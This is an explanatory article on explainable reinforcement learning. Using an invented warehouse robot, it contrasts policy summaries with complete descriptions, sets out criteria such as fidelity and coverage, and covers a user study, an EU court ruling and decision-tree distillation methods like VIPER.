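# Explaining an agent's policy to its users: summaries, complete descriptions and how to judge them

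## Policies and the ways of describing them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Robot vacuum cleaners and programs that bid for advertising space are both agents. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in every situation. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but many agents now learn theirs through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more. The learned policy is often a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights. Anyone with access can run the network to see what the agent does next, but it is much harder to work out from the weights what the agent will do in general.

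People who use an agent often need to understand its policy. An operator needs to know when to step in, a buyer which of two systems to choose, and a regulator whether to approve one. The research field that tries to help them is called explainable reinforcement learning, and its vocabulary is inconsistent. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them, so a few terms need defining first.

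### States, actions and rewards

A state is a situation as the agent represents it when it chooses an action. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which may be negative, and enters a new state. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them.

The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of arriving in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A policy π assigns each state either one action, π(*s*) = *a*, or a probability for every action, π(*a* | *s*).

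A sensible action may bring rewards only much later, so the Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) measures the total future reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on. Many agents learn estimates of these values and take the action with the highest one.

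### An invented warehouse robot

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor. Its state consists of the floor cell it stands in (100 cells, not counting the charging dock), its battery level (10 levels), whether it carries a parcel (2) and whether a person is near (2), which makes 100 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 states. It has five actions, since it can move in any of four directions or wait. Its designers reward it for each delivery, penalise it for moving while a person is near, and penalise it far more heavily if its battery runs out in an aisle.

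Once the robot has learned its policy, an engineer can write the policy down as a table of 4,000 rows. Here are five of them, for a cell that has the dock to the north and the delivery point to the east:

| Floor cell | Battery level | Parcel | Person near | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8 | yes | no | move east |
| 37 | 8 | yes | yes | wait |
| 37 | 2 | yes | no | move north |
| 37 | 2 | yes | yes | wait |
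| 37 | 1 | yes | yes | move north |

A colleague who has watched the robot for a few days gives a shorter description: "It waits if a person is near, otherwise goes to charge if the battery is low, otherwise delivers."

This sentence describes four of the five rows well, but the last row contradicts it. With a person near and the battery at its lowest level, the robot drives on towards the dock instead of waiting. It does this in every cell, with or without a parcel, so the sentence is wrong in 100 × 2 = 200 states. The Q-values explain the exception. Waiting for someone to pass takes a few seconds when the battery is healthy, but when the battery is almost empty, waiting may leave the robot stranded, and the heavy penalty for that outweighs the lighter one for moving near a person.

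Fidelity is the usual word for the agreement between an account and the policy, and its value depends on which states are counted. The sentence is wrong in 200 states. It is right in 95% of all 4,000 states, 90% of the 2,000 states with a person near, and none of the states where a person is near and the battery is at its lowest. A warehouse worker deciding whether to step in front of the robot cares about the last figure and can't learn it from the overall 95%.

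Real systems show the same pattern on a much larger scale. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre. Its complete policy for these horizontal manoeuvres is stored in five lookup tables, one for each possible previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states apiece. For every state, the table lists the expected penalty for each advisory, much like a Q-value with the sign reversed, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest. The tables take up several gigabytes, so engineers trained small neural networks to imitate them. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of these networks with the tables in every state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of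 the states where the tables chose "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where the aircraft had to turn. States that need no manoeuvre make up a large part of the tables, so an average over all states looks reassuring. The networks are compressed copies, not explanations, but an explanation written for people can fail in the same way, because the common case is easy to capture and the cases where a mistake is serious are rarer and more intricate.

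### Complete descriptions, summaries and explanations

The robot's table is a complete description, meaning that a reader can work out from it the policy's action in every state. According to the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, such a specification is "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". The chapter also distinguishes the table, which records behaviour from the outside, from the program inside the machine that produces the behaviour. This distinction matters to anyone who wants reasons, because none of the table's 4,000 rows mentions penalties or stranded robots. A reader can look up that the robot drives on in a given state, but must find the reason elsewhere.

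The table is also complete only with respect to the states as the robot represents them. The robot registers that a person is near but not where they stand or which way they are walking. It therefore treats someone approaching the same as someone leaving, but a reader can't learn this from the table alone. Every row has equal prominence, so the reader has to pick out the 200 exceptions from 3,800 other rows. Reading the whole table at two seconds a row takes more than two hours, and reading the ACAS Xu tables at the same speed would take about 28 years.

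Complete descriptions can be short, though. The same textbook chapter describes a toy vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares. If the current square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise, it moves to the other square. That rule covers every case, while a full table of the agent's responses to every possible history of perceptions would be infinite unless the history had a maximum length. The more regular a policy is, the shorter its complete description can be, and most learned policies are far less regular than this one.

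The colleague's sentence about the warehouse robot is a policy summary, a short account of what the agent does across many situations. Some papers call it a strategy summary. Its strength is that it gives the pattern, which a reader of the table would have to piece together. The sentence is false for the 200 exceptions, but adding the eight words "unless the battery is at its lowest level" after the part about waiting would correct the error while keeping the summary short. The colleague left them out because the situation had not come up in those few days. Even the corrected sentence would not be a complete description, because it does not specify the battery level at which "low" begins or the route the robot takes when it "delivers".

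Summaries can also be made of examples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes policy summarisation as demonstrating an agent's behaviour in a subset of informative states, typically as short clips. More recent work produces text. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) defines a summary as the output of a function that takes an environment and a policy and returns natural language. The two forms go wrong in different ways. Suppose a viewer sees five clips of the warehouse robot, three of which show it stopping for a person, all with a reasonably full battery. Every clip is authentic, but the viewer will conclude that the robot always stops for people. This is the same mistake as the colleague's, although this time nobody has stated it. Fidelity therefore has to cover what an account implies as well as what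 it states.

Finally, an explanation is an account, usually partial, that lets a particular person answer a question about what the agent does or why. The same words can therefore work for one person or question and fail for another. The colleague's sentence may be enough for a planner estimating how many parcels the robot will move in a day, but it gives the worker in the aisle the wrong answer in exactly the situation that could hurt them.

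### One decision or many, before or after

Suppose the robot drives past a supervisor who expected it to stop, and she asks why. The answer "Its battery was on the last level, and waiting might have left it stranded" is a local account, because it concerns one decision. It gives her a reason, which neither the table nor the colleague's summary contains, but she cannot tell from it whether the robot does this only in that aisle, only when it carries a parcel, or in all 200 states. A global account describes the robot's behaviour as a whole. The table and the summary are both global, although only the table is complete.

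In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what each method explains. They counted 192 papers about the policy as a whole, 105 about single actions and 11 about single trajectories. They argue that the field also needs to explain patterns of behaviour, which lie between the single action and the whole policy. Their example is a music service that responds to one request in ten with the same song. No single choice of that song calls for an explanation, and an explanation of the whole policy would obscure the repetition. They propose expressing such a pattern as a behaviour measure, a function that maps a policy to one number. For the warehouse robot, a suitable measure is the share of states with a person nearby in which it moves, which is 200 out of 2,000, or 0.1. The colleague's sentence implies that this share is zero, so computing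 it would expose the error, but only if someone thought to compute it.

Timing is separate from scope. The supervisor's answer came after the decision, or *ex post*. The colleague's sentence is meant for people who have not yet worked near the robot, so it comes beforehand, or *ex ante*. Local accounts usually come after the event and global ones before it, but a cautious worker can ask in advance what the robot would do in a specific situation, and an accident investigator may want the entire policy explained afterwards.

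The term "post-hoc" is easily confused with *ex post*. In much of the literature, as Saulières explains, "post-hoc" describes an explanation produced after the agent has finished learning, while "intrinsic" describes a policy that people can interpret in its own right, such as a set of rules. Neither "post-hoc" nor "intrinsic" indicates whether a particular decision has already happened. A summary extracted from a trained network and given to users before deployment is therefore both post-hoc and *ex ante*.

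### The origin of policy summarisation

Summarising policies became a research problem in its own right in 2018, when Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne set it out in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, a paper in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas. They published a longer journal version, *Summarizing agent strategies*, in 2019. Earlier researchers had summarised hierarchical plans and built interfaces through which users could question a robot. But the plan summaries suited only short-term plans for a specific goal, and the interfaces relied on users knowing what to ask. That reliance is a serious limitation, because someone who has never considered a flat battery and a passer-by together will not ask about the combination.

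Amir and colleagues thought that most existing explanation methods explained single decisions after the fact. The journal version of their paper contrasts these local explanations with global summaries, using the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation might describe why the agent prescribed a particular drug to one patient, while a global summary would show patients in a range of conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each. The researchers expected such summaries to help people who must choose between agents, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to grant it.

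They summarise a system's behaviour because they consider it "typically infeasible" to specify what the system does in each state. There are far more possible states than a person can manage. A self-driving car's state includes its speed, the weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several sensors. Even an experienced driver has never considered many of the resulting situations, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Telling users how the system works inside doesn't help much either, because people find it hard to work out a system's behaviour from its design. The paper cites older research that found users' mental models of systems to be incomplete and unstable.

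The journal version formally defines the task as choosing, given a simulator of the agent, a set of *k* state-action pairs, ⟨*s*₁, *a*₁⟩ to ⟨*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ⟩, to show to the user. The designer can fix *k* in advance or look for the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the state space well enough. With *k* = 10, a summary of the warehouse robot would contain one row in 400 of its table. Amir and Amir (2018) fixed *k* in *HIGHLIGHTS*, an algorithm that picks out short clips from simulated runs, because people cannot review what an agent does in all possible states, so the budget *k* has to limit the time and effort that reviewing takes. They point out that showing people unedited recordings would not solve this problem, because much of what an agent does is uninteresting (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and viewers may stop paying attention before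 anything important happens.

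## What an explanation must do for its user

An explanation limited to ten clips or a few sentences has to leave things out, and what to leave out depends on what the user wants to find out. Explanations and complete descriptions therefore need different tests. An engineer can test a complete description by picking states and checking that the policy's action in each one follows from the description. The warehouse robot's table of 4,000 rows passes this test even if no one reads it. An explanation passes only if a particular person can use it to answer a particular question, so testing it requires knowing who will read it and what they want to know.

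An account can pass either test and fail the other. The colleague's sentence is incomplete but serves the planner. The table is complete, but it would leave many questions unanswered even for a reader who memorised it.

### What a complete policy leaves out

Suppose a buyer has memorised all 4,000 rows of the table and wants to know how many parcels the robot delivers in an hour. She knows what the robot does in every state, but not what happens next. She also needs the transition function, which includes how fast the battery drains, how often people walk past and whether the wheels slip. On a wet floor, the table would stay the same but the robot would deliver fewer parcels.

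The table also omits the aim. An engineer who reads that the robot drives past people when its battery is almost empty can't tell whether the designers' penalties made that the better choice or whether the training went wrong. Inferring the aim from the actions may not settle this, because a single policy can be optimal under a set of reward functions, as Lage and colleagues explain. The aim becomes important when circumstances change. If staff could now swap batteries in the aisle, whether a retrained robot would wait for people would depend on how heavily the designers penalise a flat battery compared with moving near someone, and the table records neither penalty.

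A reader also can't tell which rows matter, because the table gives one action for each state and doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. For example, in cell 37, with a parcel, the battery at 8 and nobody near, moving east might have a Q-value of 9.1 and moving north 8.9, so the robot would lose very little by going north. With the battery at 1 and a person near, moving north might have a Q-value of −4 and waiting −60, so waiting would be much worse.

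An engineer could supplement the table with the transition function, the reward function and 20,000 Q-values, five for each state. The longer document would contain the answer to almost any question about the robot's behaviour, but it would be even less useful to the worker in the aisle.

### The full story and the part worth telling

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem in explaining ordinary events. In *Probability, explanation, and information*, Railton (1981) distinguished an ideal explanatory text from explanatory information. The ideal text, which nobody writes, would set out in full everything relevant to why something happened. Explanatory information is whatever reduces someone's uncertainty about what the ideal text contains, so a single remark can qualify. The engineer's enlarged document goes a little way toward an ideal text for the robot's actions, and "its battery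 was on the last level" is explanatory information taken from it.

The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar view in *Causal Explanation*, where he argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, and the history eventually includes the birth of the driver's grandmother. A complete explanation would give the whole history, which no one could ever convey. Some questions can be answered completely, such as who did it (Professor Plum), but why-questions only ever get partial answers, with a fuzzy line between enough and not enough. People who blame the tyre and people who blame the driver's drinking needn't disagree about what happened. They may be looking for different causes, such as the one that is easiest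 to fix or the one that deserves blame.

An explanation isn't good just because the listener likes it, even if the listener's interests decide what counts as a good one. Some philosophers hold a "pragmatic" view, on which explanation is entirely a matter of context and interests. According to *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993), Wesley Salmon objected that this view has no place for objective relations of relevance, and suggested that Railton's two concepts could provide one. On this approach, interests select passages from the ideal text but don't affect its content. Lewis gives the example of a man who suspects the CIA is behind every event. If the CIA had no part in this one, a good explanation tells him so, and telling him what he hopes to hear "has no merit at all". Similarly, an operator who would love to hear that the robot always stops should be told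 so only if it's true.

### Questions with a contrast

Most of the evidence on how people choose which causes to mention comes from outside computer science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation. He concluded that people rarely expect a complete cause and are used to picking one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. He also found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first. Researchers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

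Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that too. When the supervisor asks why the robot drove past her, "Its battery was on the last level" is a good answer if she expected it to stop. If she expected it to take the next aisle, the answer is useless, since the robot would have needed charging whichever aisle it took. Lewis's general rule is to mention the part of the causal history that would have been absent had the alternative happened. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over the other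 places, since it would have taken him to them too.

Contrastive questions are easier to answer, because the difference between two cases is usually much smaller than the full set of causes, and the foil (the alternative the person has in mind) shows what they have misunderstood. But people often leave the foil unstated. A system can't safely default to "rather than not doing it", because answering that question requires listing all the causes, as the philosopher Peter Lipton showed.

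Researchers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil, an alternative the asker is comparing against. According to most of the work Miller reviews, every one does, but Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also discusses, think some questions express plain curiosity about how a thing fits into the world. Whether users have a foil in mind affects how to explain a policy to them. A supervisor the robot has just surprised has one, and a good answer can be one clause long. A new employee who asks what the robot does has no particular expectation, so contrast is little help in choosing what to include in a first introduction.

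Miller's review also concerns everyday explanations of particular events, and much of its evidence comes from people explaining one another's behaviour. Applying it to global accounts of learned policies is an extrapolation and needs some care. For example, Miller finds that people are dissatisfied with statistical generalisations as explanations unless they are also given an underlying cause. "It moves in a tenth of the states with a person near" would therefore be a poor reply to the supervisor, but a safety officer drawing up a risk assessment might want exactly that number.

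Miller disagrees with Lewis about persuasion. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be preferable when the goal is to win someone's trust, and he acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from the listener's. That difference is dangerous for a worker who has to decide when to step in front of a robot, because trust is useful to the worker only where the robot's behaviour warrants it.

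### Whether a summary explains anything

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and puts accounts of "what happened" outside his scope. By that definition, neither the colleague's sentence nor a reel of clips explains anything. Lage and colleagues contrast their summaries with Miller's causal explanations and call the summaries a "non-causal description of the agent's global behavior". *Scientific Explanation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar distinction using the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants explained.

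Rachum and colleagues (2026), who propose explaining patterns of behaviour, go further and exclude policy summaries from their subject because they want answers to "why?". They distinguish the target of an explanation, the thing to be explained, from its source, the information that explains it. Their target is a behaviour. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions, they require a behaviour to consist of actions, recur across many runs, come in degrees and apply only to certain situations or certain aspects of what the agent does.

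Their behaviour measure, the function that turns a policy into one number, has all four. It depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to actions, usually averaged over a fixed set of situations, and not on what those actions lead to. A measure of how readily a robot speeds towards people would therefore have the same value whether or not the robot had ever hit anyone. The question "why does the agent prefer this action to that one?" becomes "why is this number high?" If the measure is differentiable, researchers can calculate how small changes in the network's weights would alter it, then look for the training data that pushed it up. Rachum and colleagues sketch how three existing methods could be adapted for this but don't implement any of them, and they deliberately leave open what form the explanation should take. So far they have contributed a precise way to ask questions, such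 as why the warehouse robot's measure of moving near people is 0.1 and not zero.

Summaries fare better under Lewis's theory. He argues that even the doctor's explanation in the old joke, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", carries some information about causes. It rules out that opium is inert and that the merchants sneak in to give each patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, if the supervisor learns from a summary that the robot always drives on when its battery is at the lowest level, she can rule out a sensor that failed to detect her and a fault that happened only that day. If she also knows that a stranded robot blocks the aisle for an hour, she can probably guess the rest of the explanation.

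This dispute is partly about the word "explanation". Miller allows that explanations can answer "what" and "how" questions, and he ranks "why" questions as the hardest because they require imagining what would have happened if the causes had been different. But users who mistake a description for a reason can make errors. The worker who only needs to predict the robot can manage without knowing what causes its behaviour, but the engineer needs the causes to change that behaviour, and a manager needs them to know what the robot will do after the warehouse has changed. A summary given to the engineer or the manager should come with a statement that it describes the robot's behaviour but doesn't give its causes.

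### When leaving something out misleads

A more basic objection to partial accounts is that people fill in what is left out. Anyone who hears that the robot waits for people will assume that it does so even when its battery is flat, and the summary's writer can't foresee every such assumption. If any omission can mislead, a complete description might seem safer.

Omitting nothing is also risky. Lewis counts giving people more than they can handle as one way of explaining badly, and the worker who gives up on row 300 of the table is no safer than the one with the misleading sentence. Philosophers who defend idealisation in science also reply that even a deliberate falsehood can improve an explanation. Boyle's law says that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbooks explain it by picturing molecules that never collide, although real molecules collide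 all the time. These philosophers argue that leaving out the collisions does no harm, because collisions make no difference to the law, and that it directs students to the factors that do.

This defence provides a test that an explainer can apply only by knowing the user's question. An omission is acceptable if it wouldn't change the answer. The summary "it waits if a person is near" is therefore acceptable for the planner estimating deliveries, provided the 200 exceptional states come up rarely. It is not acceptable for the worker, because the answer to the worker's question depends on those exceptions.

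The comparison with physics also makes summaries look better than they are in one respect. Physicists know that their molecules are idealised and roughly at what pressures and temperatures the simple law fails. The worker doesn't know that the colleague's sentence is simplified, or when it fails, unless somebody adds that information.

### Starting from the user's decision

The first step in explaining a policy is therefore to write down who the user is, what they have to decide and which questions they need answered. Amir and colleagues had in mind decisions such as choosing between agents or setting their autonomy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add debugging, both before an agent's release and after something has gone wrong. They warn against trying to meet every need at once, since an explanation that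 helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user judge how far to trust the agent.

For the warehouse robot, the exercise might produce this:

| User | Decision | Question | What the account needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which of two robots to choose | Where do they act differently, and what does it cost? | Situations where their actions differ, with the results |
| Shift supervisor | How long to leave it unattended | When does it do something I would forbid? | The exceptions and how often they arise |
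| Worker in the aisle | Whether to step in front of it | Will it stop for me? | The rule for stopping, and a visible sign of any exception |
| Picker sharing the floor | Which shelves to leave to the robot | Where will it go next, and what if I am in the way? | Its routes and priorities |
| Engineer | What to repair | Why does it move near people, and what would change that? | Penalties, Q-values and training history |

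No single page would suit all five people. The worker would struggle to find the fact they need in an account written for the engineer, and the engineer couldn't tell what to repair from one written for the worker.

The table also indicates what to look for in any explanation of a policy. Amir and colleagues ask for high coverage of the states likely to interest users, a reasonable length, relevance to the user's goal and enough context, such as how likely each state is. Lewis lists seven ways in which an act of explaining can go wrong, and he remarks that they would apply equally to describing any large and complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. A policy is another such structure. Putting their requirements together with the five users' needs gives seven criteria:

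- Fidelity: whatever the account states or implies should agree with what the policy does in the situations the question is about. An overall average isn't enough.
- Coverage: the account should deal with a large share of the situations that matter to this user. For the buyer, these are mainly the ones where the two robots differ.
- Brevity: the user has to be able to take it in with the time and attention available. A disorganised account can fail here even if it is short.
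- Relevance: it should address the question the user actually has. Accurate information about something else doesn't make up for missing it.
- Usable predictions: the user should be able to work out what the agent will do from things they can observe. "Unless the battery is at its lowest level" is true, but the worker can't act on it unless the robot has a battery light.
- Calibration: users should be sure where they are right and doubtful where they are likely to be wrong. A worker who already believes that robots always stop needs correcting, and a summary that never mentions the subject will leave that belief in place.
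- Stated limits: the account should make clear which situations it leaves out and how anyone knows that the rest is true. Lewis counts it as a fault when an explainer is right only by luck, and the colleague who generalised from a few days of watching was relying on luck in every situation that hadn't come up.

An engineer with access to the policy can check an account's fidelity without asking anyone to read it, and can check its coverage the same way once someone has decided which situations matter. Predictions and calibration require tests on people. Gyevnar and Towers argue for measuring "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. This is a better test than asking people whether they liked the explanation, but it must also specify which changes in behaviour are good. The colleague's sentence could change the worker's behaviour by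 persuading him to step in front of a moving robot.

### How much to tell people

Shortening an explanation reduces its coverage and often its fidelity. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this trade-off with a music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, using two terms borrowed from logic. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). Soundness is close to fidelity. Completeness in their sense is a matter of degree and resembles coverage, but concerns the system's workings rather than the situations it meets.

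The program took artists from listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each of which predicted whether the participant would like a song. Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommendations and received explanations on paper. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the explanations. To reduce soundness, they described a single tree trained to imitate the 100, or an even simpler one that used just one feature, such as loudness. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and dropped items such as a flow chart of the whole process. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had picked it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct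 ones.

People given the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, while most of those given explanations of medium soundness and completeness were near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Participants given the two highly complete versions correctly named 5.5 song features on average, against 4.3 for the others, and made fewer mistakes about features (4.6 against 6.3). High soundness alone didn't help. People given accurate but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, and the two groups given highly sound explanations voiced more doubts and requests for detail than the rest (7.0 against 3.3 per person).

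Oversimplifying caused a different problem. The group given complete but unsound explanations thought them well worth the effort, but the three lowest trust ratings came from this group. One participant couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness and never used anything else. This participant was right to be suspicious, because the real program used several features.

With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Kulesza and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. A researcher also sat with the participants and questioned them after every song, so they probably paid more attention than ordinary users would. The study gives some grounds to doubt that a single simple reason is best for users, but it doesn't support showing them everything, since even the fullest version included only four of the 100 trees on each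 song's sheet.

Its most useful finding for someone writing an explanation may be that supplying the right information wasn't enough to displace a wrong guess. Every participant had a full list of the features the program could use, but each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Participants also couldn't tell whether an explanation was false or only incomplete. Their ratings for soundness and completeness differed by an average of just 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Users who can't make this distinction depend on someone else to check the explanation.

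The order in which people receive detail may matter as much as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of training data, given either all at once or in steps that readers could open as they wished. Readers who opened the detail in steps took in much more and reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries. Detail given all at once didn't consistently help people criticise what they had read. Participants found summaries the most comfortable, which is a reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like it.

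### A court's answer

Courts have also considered the difference between disclosing a decision rule and explaining it. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and cited trade secrets as a reason for not saying more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was insufficient.

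A court in Vienna then had to work out what the company should give the customer. Its expert recommended giving her the data held on her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the European Union's highest court what the law required.

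In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. That is a contrastive explanation, with the contract she didn't get as the foil.

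The ruling covers automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it gives the warehouse worker no claim to an explanation of the robot. But the Court of Justice applied the same kind of test as above, asking what a particular person could do with the information. It also required even a simple explanation to describe accurately what the company did. The Vienna court noted that the information given to the customer, including a score, showed her to have very good credit, although the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A readable explanation can be false, and the reader may have no way of finding out. If a company claims that the details are secret, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

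## Giving users the whole policy in readable form

If a policy is short enough for users to read in full, nobody has to decide what to leave out. The two-square vacuum cleaner's policy fits in a sentence or two, and researchers have worked for years on writing learned policies almost as compactly. They have produced many readable policies, but most are imitations of the policy people wanted to understand.

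### Forms a complete description can take

The warehouse robot's table and the weights of a neural network are both complete descriptions of a policy, but they are hard to read. Researchers who want a readable policy usually write it as a decision tree, a program or a list of logical rules.

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state. Every question and every final answer is a node, and the final answers are the tree's leaves. The warehouse robot's tree might begin like this:

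- Is the battery at its lowest level? If so, go to the dock.
- If not, is a person near? If so, wait.
- If not, is the battery low? If so, go to the dock. Otherwise, deliver.

This tree restates the colleague's sentence with its error corrected, using three questions and four leaves. To make it complete, an engineer would have to define "low" and add questions about the floor cell until every path ended in one of the robot's five actions. The worker in the aisle would find nearly everything they need at the top of the finished tree, and the rest would describe the robot's route as a series of questions.

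A program can be shorter, because it can do arithmetic and name a procedure such as "take the shortest route to the dock" without spelling it out cell by cell. Logical rules have the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". A reader can understand each rule separately, but also has to know what the agent does when two rules conflict or none applies.

The best form depends on how someone wants to use it. Formal verification means proving that a policy has some property in every case within a stated range. An auditor usually starts from one recorded decision and wants to trace what led to it.

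| Form | Running the agent | Formal verification | Auditing one decision | Reading the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fast, but may take gigabytes | Check every row, if there are few enough | Find the row | Only for tiny policies |
| Network weights | The usual choice | Possible, but slow for large networks | Re-run the network, which gives the action but no rule | Impractical |
| Decision tree | Fast | Well suited | Follow one path | If it has few leaves |
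| Program | Fast | Harder if it contains loops | Trace the steps | If it is short and its variables mean something |
| Logical rules | Needs a way to settle conflicts and gaps | Well suited | Find the rules that applied | If there are few |

A short description can still be hard to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete policy for MountainCar, a test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The program calculates three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum. A reader with a calculator can find the action in any state, but few people could tell how the car will behave from sums such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575.

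### Distilling a network into a tree

Engineers seldom write such a tree by hand. They usually train a network and then fit the tree to it, a process known as distillation. The tree is then a surrogate, a simpler policy built to imitate the original. A method that many later researchers have built on is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to get small trees out of large networks. It works like this:

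1. Run the trained network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a sample of states according to these weights, and fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Run the tree, record the states that it reaches, label them with the network's actions and add them to the collection. Then weight the states and fit a new tree.

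After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

The fifth step matters because the tree's mistakes take it into situations the network never reaches. If the warehouse robot's network always sets off to charge in good time, its runs contain no example of a nearly flat battery in the far corner. A tree that sets off slightly too late will end up in that situation with no example to imitate. Kohler and colleagues compared the two approaches on simple control problems and simulated robots, and found that surrogates fitted only to the network's own runs did worse than those fitted over repeated rounds.

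The weight of a state *s* is *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the total future reward expected if the network chooses every action from *s* onwards, and minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose the two actions given earlier for each state of the warehouse robot in cell 37 were the best and the worst. With a healthy battery and nobody near, the weight is 9.1 − 8.9 = 0.2. With the battery at its lowest and a person near, it is −4 − (−60) = 56. If the robot reached both states equally often, VIPER would draw the dangerous one 280 times as often, so a tree that chose the wrong action there would fit the sample badly.

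Imitations tend to capture the common case and miss the serious one, and the weighting counteracts this. It can't help with a state that never came up in the runs, which was also the colleague's problem.

In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score of 21. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. Cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, needed only three nodes (one question and two actions). For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

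### The tree is a different policy

A distilled tree is a complete description of the agent's policy only if engineers run the tree in place of the network. If the network still chooses the agent's actions, users who read the tree get an approximate summary of the policy, because the tree only imitates the network.

A tree and the network it was distilled from can earn similar rewards without being equivalent, and sometimes their rewards differ. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees earned about as much as their networks, but the half-cheetah tree earned 5,023 and its network 8,898. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the tree earned 233 and the network 149. That tree is the better choice for landing the spacecraft, but it may be a poor guide to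 the network, because a tree that scores so much higher probably acts differently in situations that matter.

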